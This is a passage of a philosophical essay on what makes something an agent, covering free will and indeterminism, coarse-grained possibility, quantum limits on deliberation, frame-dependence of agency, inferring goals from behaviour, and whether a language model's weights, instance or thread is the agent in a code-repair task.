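This is a good answer to the claim that chance destroys agency. But the breaking is his doing because he meant to break the glass and hit it, and both would still be true if the glass had been certain to break. The example therefore shows that an action can have an undetermined outcome, but gives no reason to think that it must. Kane's case of conflict is also harder than the table case, because the woman is trying to do two incompatible things, and her trying doesn't explain why one effort succeeded and the other didn't.

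A believer in agent causation can say that the woman herself made the difference at nine o'clock, but, as with Chisholm's brain event, nobody can say what that consists in beyond her arm going up.

### Two futures at a higher level

Christian List agrees with Steward that agents need real alternatives, but thinks they can have them in a deterministic universe. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2011), he points out that determinism leaves only one future *physically* possible. To conclude that only one action is possible for the agent, we have to assume that whatever is physically impossible is also impossible for her, and he denies this. By "she could have done otherwise" he means that two futures are open to her, not just, as Moore proposed, that she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to.

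A small universe shows how this could be. Let its complete physical state be a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. At each step the number doubles, and if the result is 1 or more, we subtract 1. This rule leaves nothing to chance. Now describe the universe more coarsely, as "low" if the number is below 0.5 and "high" otherwise, and compare two starting states, *s*₁ = 0.2 and *s*₂ = 0.3:

| Step | From *s*₁ | Coarse state | From *s*₂ | Coarse state |
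|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | low | 0.3 | low |
| 2 | 0.4 | low | 0.6 | high |
| 3 | 0.8 | high | 0.2 | low |

Each number has exactly one future, but the coarse state "low" at step 1 can lead to either "low" or "high" at step 2 because it includes both *s*₁ and *s*₂. If "low" stands for a woman with her hand on the table and "high" for her hand in the air, then at the coarse level her hand may either rise or stay on the table at the next step.

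List uses σ for the function that maps physical states to higher-level ones, so here σ(*s*₁) = σ(*s*₂) = low. At either level, something is possible at a given time if it happens in at least one permitted history that matches the actual history up to that time. If the universe started at *s*₁, only the actual physical history matches. At the higher level, the history that started at *s*₂ also matches, because both begin with "low". Biehl and Polani also define action by comparing possible histories, but they hold the entity's surroundings fixed, whereas List holds fixed the combined higher-level state of the agent and her surroundings.

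For real people, the higher level is the one that psychology and economics describe in terms of beliefs, desires and options. List argues that to explain why a taxi driver takes us where we asked to go, we have to suppose that he could have gone elsewhere and had a reason not to. List also thinks that the best science of any domain is our best guide to what exists in it. He concludes that if the sciences of behaviour have to assume that people have options, then people do have them.

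List finds support in how we use the word "can". The linguist Angelika Kratzer argued in 1977 that it always means "can, in view of" something, which the context usually supplies. In view of the available transport, a Londoner can fly to Paris, but in view of her bank balance, perhaps she can't. When a court asks whether a murderer could have acted differently, it means in view of certain facts about him and his situation, not the position of every particle. Knowles agrees in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility* that such context dependence is a powerful resource for compatibilists, but calls List's agent-level version of it questionable.

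### Is it only ignorance?

The obvious objection is that the second future is open only to someone who doesn't know the microstate. Anyone who knew the universe was at 0.2 would know the woman's hand would stay on the table. Saying it might go up is then like saying a face-down card might be the ace.

List replies that being higher-level doesn't make something less real. Physics doesn't mention beliefs and desires either, yet few people conclude that nobody has any. He thinks that if we accept the woman's beliefs as real, we should accept her options as real too.

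The comparison breaks down at an important point. If we learn everything about the woman's particles, we still find that she believed the waiter could see her, because her belief supervenes on the particles. But we also find that her hand wasn't going to go up, so the alternative is gone. List can answer that adding detail changes the question from what is possible for an agent to what is possible for a collection of particles. That describes his view fairly, but Steward was asking whether anything at all had already fixed what the woman would do, and something had if the universe was at 0.2.

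Coarse-graining also makes it very easy for a system to count as having an open future. A tossed coin has two possible futures if we leave out its exact speed and spin, and so does a thermostat if we leave out the temperature. List himself says that his model can show how chance arises in a deterministic world. So having two possible futures at a higher level doesn't make something an agent, and a definition of agency needs something else to distinguish the woman from the coin.

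The amount of detail in a description matters too. Suppose a woman faces two doors that look alike in every way psychology would record, but a microscopic catch holds one of them shut. A description that omits the catch would imply that she can walk through either door. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses a case involving an atomic slit to show that physical details can affect what an agent can do. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) builds a probabilistic model on assumptions that he says List is committed to. In this model, physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the level of agents.

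List also faces the problem of luck. If the woman's whole psychological state is compatible with either movement, it seems a fluke which one occurs. He answers that an action can be possible without being rational. Luther could have withdrawn his criticism of the Church, but only standing by it fitted his convictions, so what he did was no fluke. This answer works well when the agent's reasons favour one option. When they are evenly balanced, as perhaps between coffee and tea, some microscopic detail that is not one of her reasons determines what she chooses, which seems harmless at least when the choice is between drinks.

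List says that a successful deterministic psychology would prove him wrong. If a person's beliefs, desires and circumstances always fixed what she did next, she would have no options even at his higher level. He doubts that psychology will turn out to be deterministic, because genes, upbringing and education explain only part of the variation in people's behaviour. Van Inwagen's worry was almost the reverse. He restricted his argument to the laws of physics, and allowed that determinism by laws about voluntary behaviour might be compatible with free will.

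### Can a quantum system deliberate?

Those who want physics itself to leave the future open usually appeal to quantum mechanics. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, ask whether a system that used only quantum processes could be an agent. They require an agent to:

- build a model of the world;
- use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions;
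- reliably perform the action with the best expected result.

Someone deciding whether to walk to work might think there is a 0.8 chance of rain, and value exercise at +5 and getting wet at −10. Walking then has an expected value of 0.8 × (5 − 10) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, so she should take the bus if its expected value is higher. To compare the two, she has to use what she knows about the weather at least twice, once for walking and once for the bus, so in effect she copies it.

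Quantum systems can't copy freely. The simplest of them, a qubit, has two basic states, |0⟩ and |1⟩, but can also be in a combination of them, *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩. If *a* and *b* are ordinary real numbers, *a*² and *b*² are the probabilities of finding 0 and 1 on measurement. As long as nothing disturbs the system, it evolves linearly, so what happens to a combination is the combination of what happens to its parts. Suppose a machine copies both basic states correctly, turning |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Linearity then forces it to turn *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩ into

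*a*|0⟩|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩|1⟩

whereas two separate copies would be

*a*²|0⟩|0⟩ + *ab*|0⟩|1⟩ + *ab*|1⟩|0⟩ + *b*²|1⟩|1⟩

These are the same only if *a* or *b* is zero. Physicists call the general result the no-cloning theorem. It prevents a purely quantum system from copying unknown states of its surroundings into a model, and from copying the model to try out several actions. The system could instead move a state from its surroundings into its memory, but then its model would describe a state that its surroundings were no longer in.

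Approximate copies are possible but poor. With the best general method for making two copies, each copy has a 5/6 probability of passing a test for being the original. For *M* copies the probability is (2*M* + 1)/(3*M*), which falls towards 2/3 as *M* grows. A state picked at random would pass half the time.

Adlam and colleagues then suppose that the surroundings happen to contain as many identical qubits as the system needs. The system can now model its options, but it still can't reliably choose between them. Suppose its goal is for a qubit to be 0, and it can either leave the qubit alone or flip it. It tries each option on a spare qubit and lets the two results control what it does to a third. This works every time if the qubits are all definitely 0 or all definitely 1. If each has a 75 per cent chance of being found as 0, the system would succeed 75 per cent of the time by leaving the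 third qubit alone, but it does worse by deliberating. The trials don't clearly favour either option, and the third qubit becomes entangled with the spare ones. In the circuit that Adlam and colleagues describe, it ends up as 0 only 62.5 per cent of the time.

A purely quantum system lacks a fixed set of alternatives, known in advance, that includes every state it could be in. Large objects get such a set from decoherence, a process in which constant interaction with their surroundings leaves them, for practical purposes, in definite states such as definite positions. These states can be copied, so a brain or a computer can deliberate even if everything is fundamentally quantum mechanical.

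This proof counts against theories that deliberation happens in delicate quantum states in the brain. It counts less against libertarians, because Adlam and colleagues define "purely quantum" to exclude collapse, the random jump to a definite result that many physicists believe happens on measurement. Without collapse, quantum states evolve deterministically, so the system shown not to be an agent is a deterministic one. A libertarian who locates free choice in collapses can therefore accept the whole proof.

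Adlam and colleagues raise a separate problem for Kane. A brain might do all its modelling classically and leave only the final choice to a collapse, but Kane wanted chance to be at work throughout the effort of deciding. They ask how the woman could start to consider a third intention if she is already in a superposition of two, and they leave the question open. Their conditions are also far too demanding for Steward's spiders, let alone bacteria. They say that a system that only reacts, and never compares options, needs no copies and could be purely quantum.

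### Whether anyone could tell

The most direct test would be to rewind the universe to just before nine o'clock many times and see whether the woman's arm always did the same thing, but nobody can do this. Observing an exact duplicate of her instead is also impossible, because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied, according to the no-cloning theorem.

Watching her more closely wouldn't settle it either, as the doubling universe shows. Written in binary, the starting number is a string of zeros and ones. Doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and the state is "low" when the first digit after the point is 0 and "high" when it is 1. The coarse history is therefore the sequence of digits in the starting number. If that number was picked at random, the digits have the same statistics as tosses of a fair coin, and an observer who sees only "low" and "high" can't tell the deterministic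 rule from a series of tosses.

A better instrument lets an observer predict further ahead, but only for a limited number of steps. If she can read ten binary digits, she can predict the next nine steps, but not the tenth. A machine that tossed a coin at every step and put the result at the end of a queue of ten digits would give her the same readings. List cites a 2009 paper by Charlotte Werndl on whether deterministic and indeterministic descriptions are observationally equivalent.

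Physics is in a similar position. On the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, a uranium atom decays at a random moment, while on Louis de Broglie and David Bohm's interpretation, variables that we can't observe determine when it decays. List concludes that science has neither proved determinism nor ruled it out. Physicists might one day prefer a deterministic theory because it is simpler or explains more, but they would be judging theories as a whole, and watching people or animals wouldn't help them do that.

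Suppose two universes look the same to observers, but only one is deterministic. In both, a cat turns when the mouse turns. Experimenters who moved the mouse would get the same results in either universe, and so would a biologist who examined the cat's cells. If Steward is right that action needs an undetermined future, the cat acts only in the universe that isn't deterministic, and no one in either universe could find out whether the cat they were watching was acting.

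That doesn't refute her, because a condition can be necessary even if nobody can check it. But an undetermined future can't be what separates agents from other things, since in an undetermined universe the atoms of a stone are undetermined too. She could also reply that we are more certain that cats act than we are of any theory in physics. We probably are, but our certainty comes from how cats behave, and they would behave the same way whether or not the universe was determined.

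## Whether agency belongs to the system or to the observer

If we call cats agents because of how they behave, someone has to distinguish the cat from the carpet and describe its movements as stalking. None of its particles stalks anything. A materialist will usually say that a cat, like a rock or a hammer, is an abstraction, a convenient way to describe a great many particles. Valentine, who started the online discussion *What is an agent in reductionist materialism?*, thinks this answer is circular when it is used to explain agents.

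### An abstraction for whom?

Valentine accepts that rocks are abstractions, and thinks that even the *Odyssey* isn't deeply mysterious once we bring in some facts about brains. Calling something a hammer implicitly involves an agent who recognises it as a hammer, but that agent isn't part of the hammer, so we can define the two separately. If an agent is also an abstraction, though, we seem to need an agent to do the abstracting before we can say what an agent is.

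One reply was that abstractions can be defined without reference to an agent. Another was that agents needn't be able to use abstractions, since insects are agents. Both seem right. A definition of an agent is circular only if it uses the notion of an agent, either openly or inside one of its other terms. An anatomist needs her eyes to study eyes, but she can define an eye in terms of lenses and light-sensitive cells, without referring to the person studying it.

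One contributor outlined a definition meant to avoid this. It starts with a universe regular enough for a compressed description, then looks for lasting things in it that turn free energy into entropy, as stars do. An agent is roughly one of these things that also contains a small model of its surroundings and uses energy to preserve both the model and itself. The contributor admits that the outline has holes, and the largest is probably in the meaning of "model". But "compressed" doesn't presuppose an agent, because whether a short program can print a long string of digits is a matter of mathematics, even if nobody ever looks for the program.

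Part of Valentine's worry remains, because a definition may leave some choices to the person applying it. Biehl and Polani's rule for grouping rooms by their effect on a thermostat's switch doesn't mention an observer, but anyone applying it must first decide where the thermostat's memory ends and its environment begins.

### Four choices

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every judgement about agency involves choices of this kind. They adapt Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions into four: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. Someone has to choose how to apply each condition, and Abel and colleagues call this set of four choices a reference frame.

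Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick illustrates the choice of boundary. Depending on the activity, we may count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. The boundary of a learning program might likewise include a random-number generator and every layer of a neural network, or only the last few layers. Quantities such as the program's best policy can change with the boundary.

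Whether a system acts at all can depend on where the boundary between it and its environment lies. Suppose a robot turns left or right according to a random bit that a generator produced a moment earlier. If the generator is part of the environment, anyone who knows the environment's state knows which way the robot will turn, so the uncertainty that Biehl and Polani use to detect action is zero. If the generator is part of the robot, the uncertainty is at least one bit, so the robot acts.

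The source of an action can also depend on the frame. We don't normally call a wall the source of its own fall when a wrecking ball knocks it over, but a bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats. We might use a causal model to test such judgements, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the agents they find depend on which variables the model includes.

Abel and colleagues quote Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A program that turns left at red lights and right at green ones is adaptive if we look for changes in its output, but not if we look for changes in its rule.

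Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and offer no formal proof. Some of their claims are weaker than their conclusion. Their claim about the source of action is only that, in some cases, two plausible sets of variables lead to opposite answers, so all plausible sets might still lead to the same answer about a cat.

Agency also need not vary between frames just because each of its four conditions does. Whether it is noon or midnight depends on longitude, but it is never both at once in the same place. A stone might likewise meet each condition in some frame but never meet all four in the same frame. To rule this out, Abel and colleagues would have to show that an observer can combine the four choices freely.

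### What behaviour leaves open about goals

Abel and colleagues' argument is strongest for goals. We can say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and even that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues ask what makes these goals meaningless when others are meaningful.

The problem is familiar from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour. Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng were the first to point out that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, since no action is then better than another. An unchanging bit met Biehl and Virgo's definition for the same reason.

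More observation can often narrow the possibilities. If a driver always takes the motorway, she may like motorways or want to arrive early, and we can find out by watching what she does when the motorway is slow. But this assumes she is good at getting what she wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption, so an observer must infer both a reward function, *R*, and a planner, *p*, which turns rewards into a policy. A pair fits a person's policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*.

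Suppose a man plays chess well but always falls for one particular trap, and we already know what he would do in every position. All of these explanations fit:

| What he wants (*R*) | How he chooses (*p*) |
|---|---|
| To win | He plans well but has one blind spot |
| Nothing | He would make these moves whatever he wanted |
| To make exactly the moves he makes | He always does what he wants |
| To avoid exactly the moves he makes | He always does what he least wants |
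| To lose | He plans for the opposite of what he wants, with the same blind spot |

Watching him for longer can't help, because the explanations agree about every move in every position.

We cannot reject all the strange explanations as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes something. We can derive the man's policy from any explanation that fits by applying the planner to the reward. That step is short, so no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the policy. Another short step takes us from the policy to the explanation on which he wants nothing, so that explanation is nearly as simple as any that fits. For example, if the policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and each step takes 10, every explanation that fits takes at least 990 bits, and the one on which he wants nothing takes at most 1,010.

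A difference of 20 bits could still matter a great deal, because if each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, 20 bits amount to odds of about a million to one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need their claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the strange ones. This is plausible, because the sensible explanation has to specify which of the man's moves are mistakes, which can't be determined from his moves alone. The explanation that he wants to lose is also about as simple as the explanation that he wants to win, since a short instruction can reverse both the reward and the planner.

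Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the sensible explanation could be the shortest in a sufficiently contrived programming language. They set such languages aside as unreasonable, although which languages are reasonable is a long-standing open problem. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, and that these can't come from observation.

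This result concerns only what an observer can infer from the man's behaviour, so it doesn't show that there is no fact about what he wants. Someone who opened up a chess computer could see whether it compares the results of different moves or reads its moves from a list. But looking inside wouldn't let her tell a computer that wants to win from one that wants to lose and plans for the opposite, because choosing the highest score is the same process as reversing the sign of every score and choosing the lowest.

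But this seems a poor reason to doubt that the computer is trying to win. Wanting something means, at least in part, tending to do what gets it. The computer reliably wins, so anyone who says it wants to lose is misusing the word "want". Some of the assumptions an observer needs may therefore be part of what it means to have a goal.

### Necessary choices and arbitrary ones

Abel and colleagues say that an observer must choose a frame and that the choice is arbitrary. A property such as velocity can depend on the frame without being a matter of opinion. Suppose a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30. Her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Neither figure is her real velocity, but anyone can measure either, and each is the only right answer in its frame. A simple rule converts one figure into the other. Observers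 in every frame also agree on some facts, such as whether she catches up with the man in front of her.

The robot's boundary works similarly. Anyone who knows how the robot and the generator work can calculate the uncertainty with the generator inside or outside the boundary. Nobody has a comparable rule for goals and adaptation, and Abel and colleagues leave even the exact definition of a frame to future work.

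In another respect, the choice is less arbitrary for agency than for velocity. Physicists can use any steadily moving frame because the laws of mechanics take the same form in all of them, but some boundaries are more useful than others. A boundary around half a cat and a table leg would be of little help in predicting what either would do. Abel and colleagues suggest, following Dennett, that an observer might choose a frame for its power to predict or explain. They are unsure which principles for choosing are defensible, but if any is, the choice isn't arbitrary.

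*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) builds the choices into its definition of an agent. An investigator first decides how to group detailed states into objects, what counts as visible from outside, and over what periods to look. She also specifies a policy by which the object maintains itself. Relative to these choices, something is an agent if:

- there are states from which it can keep itself within safe limits;
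- it remains recognisable as one object over the chosen period;
- its available actions can make a difference to what is visible outside.

The paper calls this dependence "not an arbitrary observer effect" because the choices help specify the level of description. The paper compares systems only when the choices match, just as we compare the speeds of two cars only if we measure both relative to the road.

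Kagan and colleagues reject frame-dependence in a footnote, objecting that it "makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", so agency could no longer be objective. That would follow if observers could decide as they liked whether a system is an agent. But a property can be both relative and objective, just as chocolate is objectively poisonous to dogs but not to people.

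Their own method also involves choices. They chose the length of the windows in which they measured a device's response, and they note that too long a window could average out a real change. This choice doesn't threaten objectivity, because the drift is there whatever window they use. But the device's class also depends on whether they count the drifting quantity as part of its state or part of its rule, and they can't determine that from any recording.

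Ohmura and colleagues similarly object that judgments based on the intentional stance may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes. They prefer an account in which the system itself initiates its actions. But their account also depends on a choice about what to include in the physical base.

It may be enough to say that agency is real at a certain level of description. *DiFrisco and Gawne response*, a reply to two critics of biological agency, defends agency as a real property of organisms that arises from molecular and evolutionary mechanisms. It compares agency to phase transitions such as boiling. The comparison helps because a single molecule doesn't boil. We can speak of boiling only if we choose to describe large numbers of molecules together, but that choice doesn't make the water boil.

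Whether a system counts as an agent sometimes depends on the observer's abilities rather than on how she chooses to look at it. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* discusses theorems on which a system acts like an agent if you can't pump resources out of it. Suppose a trader will pay a penny to swap an apple for a pear, another to swap the pear for a plum, and a third to swap the plum for the apple. Anyone who notices can repeat these trades until the trader has no money left. One speaker would say only that a system is "agent-like with respect to you", presumably because someone more skilled may be able to exploit a trader you can't.

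A contributor to *What is an agent in reductionist materialism?* suggests a way to make agency depend less on the observer. To an amateur, the chess champion Garry Kasparov looks like an agent because his plans beat any she can think of. The test becomes more objective if we instead measure the complexity of the simplest program that could play as well as Kasparov against any opponent.

### Kosoy's viewpoint agent

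Vanessa Kosoy, an AI researcher who also contributed to the discussion, takes the observer, or "viewpoint agent", as basic. She argues that before we can talk about physics, we have to know what a theory of physics is and how to tell whether one is true, and that this requires an agent that forms hypotheses and can consider different ways of acting. In her view, all other agents are programs that the universe is running, and they emerge from physics much as rocks do.

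Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* defines precisely what it means for the universe to run a program. In this theory, a hypothesis covers both the physical state of the universe and what each program would output. It must include the outputs because no agent can calculate them all in advance. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical state of the universe depends on what the program outputs.

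Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and the viewpoint agent has no idea which. It does know that a certain lamp will be lit with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if the output is 0. The distance between these two cases is

½ × (|0.9 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.8|) = 0.7

so the probability that the universe runs the program is at least 0.7. If the lamp had the same chance of being lit either way, it would give no evidence that the program was running.

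The theory gives only a minimum because a closer look at the universe might always reveal some small feature that depends on the program. It can therefore show that a program is running but never that it isn't. This is awkward for a definition of agency, which has to exclude things like stones. One could count only programs shown to be running, but then some agents might not count until someone had looked closely enough.

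To be an agent, a program must also have a high score on a measure called *g*. With logarithms to base 2,

*g* = −log₂ Pr[a random policy does at least as well as the program's own]

Here a policy "does well" if its expected loss is low, and a loss function is like a reward function in reverse. If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as the program's, then *g* is 10. If every outcome has the same loss, every policy does equally well and *g* is zero, so the goal that fits every policy no longer makes anything an agent.

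Goals invented to fit a particular program are harder to exclude. For any program, we can find a loss function that makes its policy the best. But Kosoy and Appel suggest drawing the random policies from a distribution that favours simple ones. If a policy *l* bits long has a probability of at least 2⁻ˡ, then *g* can't exceed *l*, because a random draw has at least that probability of picking the same policy and so doing equally well. A stone's policy of doing nothing takes very few bits to describe, so it scores low whatever goal we invent for it. A long list of random moves could still score highly on a goal designed to fit it.

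Which programs are running also depends partly on what the viewpoint agent believes. If the agent is already certain of a program's output, then under the theory that output counts as a fact the universe contains. Kosoy says, for example, that the universe is always running "2+2". Two agents that knew different things might therefore disagree about which programs were running.

Kosoy nevertheless thinks that different agents in the same universe can probably agree. When an agent learns something, its knowledge becomes part of the physical state of the universe. A second agent that knows the first is a rational physicalist must therefore accept that whatever the first one learns becomes a fact the universe contains. Kosoy and Appel conclude only that such facts may be objective in a sense, and they leave a more formal theory to future work. Their argument concerns what one agent must accept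 about another, and it doesn't show that two agents with different initial beliefs would independently identify the same programs as agents.

Kosoy may be right that we can't know anything about physics without a viewpoint agent, but this doesn't make agency fundamental to what exists. Astronomers need telescopes to discover distant galaxies, which existed before telescopes did. In her own theory, a hypothesis describes the universe from a bird's-eye view and needn't assume that it contains any agent. The viewpoint agent can find itself in the universe because it knows its own source code, and another observer could study it there like any other running program. The hypothesis is still somebody's belief, but that is true of all hypotheses, including those about things that aren't agents, such as rocks.

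The theory also has difficulty accounting for human values. It implies that running more programs never makes things worse, so an agent can't consider any world worse than the destruction of everything. Many people would say some worlds are worse than that, and Kosoy calls this the strongest objection to the theory.

### Would different observers find the same agents?

If observers who used different boundaries, variables and starting assumptions still identified the same agents, the most likely explanation would be something about the systems themselves. Agreement among people is weaker evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and infer that people share normative assumptions, since behaviour alone couldn't have produced the agreement. Shared assumptions may also partly explain why people agree that cats are agents and stones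 are not.

A better test would use computer programs as observers. The programs would only have to turn a record of events into a list, so they needn't be agents, and the test would not reintroduce Valentine's circle. Experimenters could create many small simulated worlds and give every program the complete history of each. All the programs would use the same definition of an agent, because otherwise they might disagree only about what the word means. They would differ in their frames, which the experimenters would fix in advance without consulting anyone's opinion about which things were agents.

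Each program would list the regions it classified as agents and predict how they would respond to a change that was not in the record. The experimenters would then make the change to test the predictions, because two programs could produce the same list even if it had no predictive value.

Some agreement would occur by chance. If two programs each picked 10 regions out of 100 at random, they would have one in common on average, so an overlap of eight would be striking. The experimenters should also include worlds with histories scrambled so that no agents were left to find. If the programs agreed about agents in those worlds too, they would probably share a bias.

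No system could pass in every frame, since someone can always devise a frame in which the wall acts when the wrecking ball hits it. A reasonable test would count only frames that help predict the results of the experimenters' changes. That requirement doesn't mention agents, so it doesn't presuppose which systems will pass.

In Orseau and colleagues' method, changing the weights of the device descriptions barely affected the verdict on the triangle's bending route but left the verdict on the straight corridor undecided. The first verdict therefore seems to reflect the triangle's path, while the second depends heavily on the observer's starting assumptions.

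Two programs might give different answers about whether a stick is part of a robot, yet both predict that the robot will use it to knock down an apple. A rule might then translate one program's list into the other's, as a rule converts the passenger's velocity from one frame to another. But if the programs predicted equally well but gave different answers about whether there was an agent at all, and no such rule connected those answers, Abel and colleagues would have good reason to call the choice between frames arbitrary.

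## Which part of an AI system could be the agent

An AI system that works through text has no obvious body, unlike a robot holding a stick, where an observer only has to decide whether the stick is part of the robot. Suppose a company uses a language model to repair an online shop's checkout program, which undercharges some customers. The model produces a command, such as "open the file that calculates discounts". Ordinary software carries it out, adds the result to the text so far and passes the longer text back to the model, which produces the next command. The system also keeps a file of notes, with entries like "discount counted twice; tax code fine". Halfway through, the company moves the job from a server in Virginia to one in Texas. After forty commands, the shop charges the right prices.

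If an agent did this, it presumably took part from start to finish, received the test results and produced the commands.

### The candidates

A language model extends a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights are billions of numbers set during training. A forward pass is one calculation that uses the weights and the text so far to give a probability for every possible next token. A sampler picks one token, which is added to the text before the next pass. If the model produces 200 tokens for each command, the repair takes 8,000 passes. An instance is one running copy of the model with its own context and history, which here means all the passes in this repair. The tool loop is the ordinary software around the instance that carries out commands and stores the notes. The character is the careful programmer portrayed in the text, who writes "I'll check the discount code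 first".

| Candidate | Takes part from start to finish? | Receives the test results? | Produces the commands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | yes | no | not by themselves |
| One forward pass | no | yes, if they are already in the text | one token at most |
| Server in Virginia | no | until the move | until the move |
| Instance | yes, if it survives the move | yes | yes |
| Instance with tool loop and notes | yes, if it survives the move | yes | yes, and carries them out |
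| Character | as long as the text keeps it up | through the instance | through the instance |

The weights are the same numbers in Virginia and Texas, but they do nothing on a drive that no computer is using. Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* argues that we are addressing neither the abstract model nor a piece of hardware. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists his reasons for rejecting the model. It is an abstract function that might never run anywhere, and it doesn't change during a conversation, whereas whatever we are talking to does. It also behaves so differently in different conversations that no one set of beliefs and desires fits it. The same model may be repairing the shop's program in one conversation and helping a customer write an angry letter to the shop in another. The weights could still be part of an agent, as a person's long-term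 memory is.

A single forward pass does take in the test results, and it can also represent a word the model has yet to write. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was given a line about a carrot and had to add a rhyming one. Researchers found a representation of the word "rabbit" active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the new line. The finished line ended in "rabbit". But such a plan takes effect only through later passes. Each pass stores vectors (lists of numbers) for its token in a cache, and later passes draw on them. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the pass at token 101 has 64,000 such links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. So a pass seems to be a stage in the repair, much as a moment of brain activity is a stage in walking across a room.

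Every candidate in the table depends on physical events. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) calls language models disembodied but not immaterial, since they run on racks of computers in data centres. "Disembodied" here means that they have no body through which to interact continuously with a lasting world of objects. The weights exist as electric charges on a drive, and a forward pass is a burst of current in some chips. The instance is a long series of such bursts, first in Virginia and then in Texas. Like a glider, it has no matter of its own, but everything that happens in it also happens in some piece of hardware.

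### From Virginia to Texas

If the agent were the server in Virginia, one agent would have found the fault and another would have fixed it. Two agents could share a repair, as workers on different shifts often share a job, but data centres mix up conversations and hardware far more thoroughly than shift work mixes up jobs and workers. They may split one conversation among several chips or send its successive steps to different states, and a single chip may process many conversations at once. During its half of the repair, the server in Virginia was probably also producing parts of many unrelated conversations.

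Beckmann and Butlin borrow a distinction from the philosopher Derek Shiller. One can start with a physical system and ask whether it has the right organisation, or start with the organisation and let that determine which hardware is involved. The second approach suits language models better, and Biehl treats a glider the same way.

What operators transfer in the move also matters. The server in Texas has its own copy of the weights, so operators usually send it only the text, because storing and transferring the cache takes a lot of memory and bandwidth. The server then rebuilds the cache by running the model over that text, and the rebuilt states match the old ones apart from tiny rounding differences. Beckmann and Butlin allow that this may be one instance whose internal states the operators interrupted and restored, or two instances, the second of which begins by repeating the first one's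 history. If the operators sent the cache itself, there would be little reason to count two instances.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anyone persists through such a conversation. The online essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* quotes his comparison with a medical practice where patients see a different doctor each time. Each doctor receives a full transcript of earlier appointments, but no patient would accept that they had the same doctor all along. The essay replies that these doctors have different brains and different pasts. To match a language model, each new doctor would need the last one's brain state and history of experience, and it would then be much less clear that the patient had a new doctor.

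Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch differently, arguing that the links between passes carry far more than a transcript could. This describes what happens on one server well, but it doesn't help with the move, since only the text travels to Texas. A better reply is that the text and the weights are enough, because a computer can use them to work out everything in the cache again. The instance in Texas represents the fault in the same way and gives practically the same probabilities to each possible next command, so nobody could tell from the commands when the move took place. Someone who still insists that the repairer changed must be relying on the break in the physical process, and on the same grounds a teleporter that destroyed a traveller and built an exact replica on Mars would have killed her. Birch is also asking whether a conscious companion could be present throughout, but an agent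 may not need to be conscious.

Shanahan points out that an operator can suspend a language model between two tokens for any length of time without changing its output. A cook can't pause like that, because the pan would boil over. However, Shanahan explicitly excludes systems that use tools, and the repair is more like cooking than he thinks conversation is. If the company suspended the model for a week during the repair, a colleague might rewrite the discount code, and the model's next command would then operate on a different program.

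### Instances and threads

Chalmers calls what we talk to when we use an AI system a quasi-agent. It has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. This is Dennett's test, without the claim that anything that passes it really has the belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's admission that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the flat.

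According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers thinks the thing we address should:

- process the inputs and produce the outputs that it seems to;
- persist through the conversation;
- have apparent beliefs and desires that fit together;
- have the ones that our theory attributes to it;
- be a single, unified system.

He concludes that it is a thread, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation so far from the previous step. The thread exists even though its steps run on different machines, just as an online shopping cart exists even though it runs on hardware all over the world.

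A thread differs from an instance only when the model changes. Some services pass a conversation from a fast model to a more powerful one. Chalmers thinks the same quasi-agent continues, while Beckmann and Butlin think a second mind takes over. The new model has different weights and can't use the old model's cached vectors, so it must build its own from the text. If a different model had taken over after the first two words of the line about the rabbit, it might have ended the line with "habit" instead.

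If another model took over the repair partway through, how much carried over would depend on how much the first model had written down. The note "discount counted twice" would carry over, but an unwritten plan to check the rounding next might not. The thread is therefore a better candidate for the agent here than in the rhyme, because the notes record most of what the later commands depend on.

The agent was easier to identify in older AI programs. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that a classical agent kept its beliefs, desires and intentions in permanent stores and consulted them together whenever it acted, and that agents built on language models work differently. The notes file only partly replaces those stores, because an entry can affect a command only if the loop has put it into the text the model is processing.

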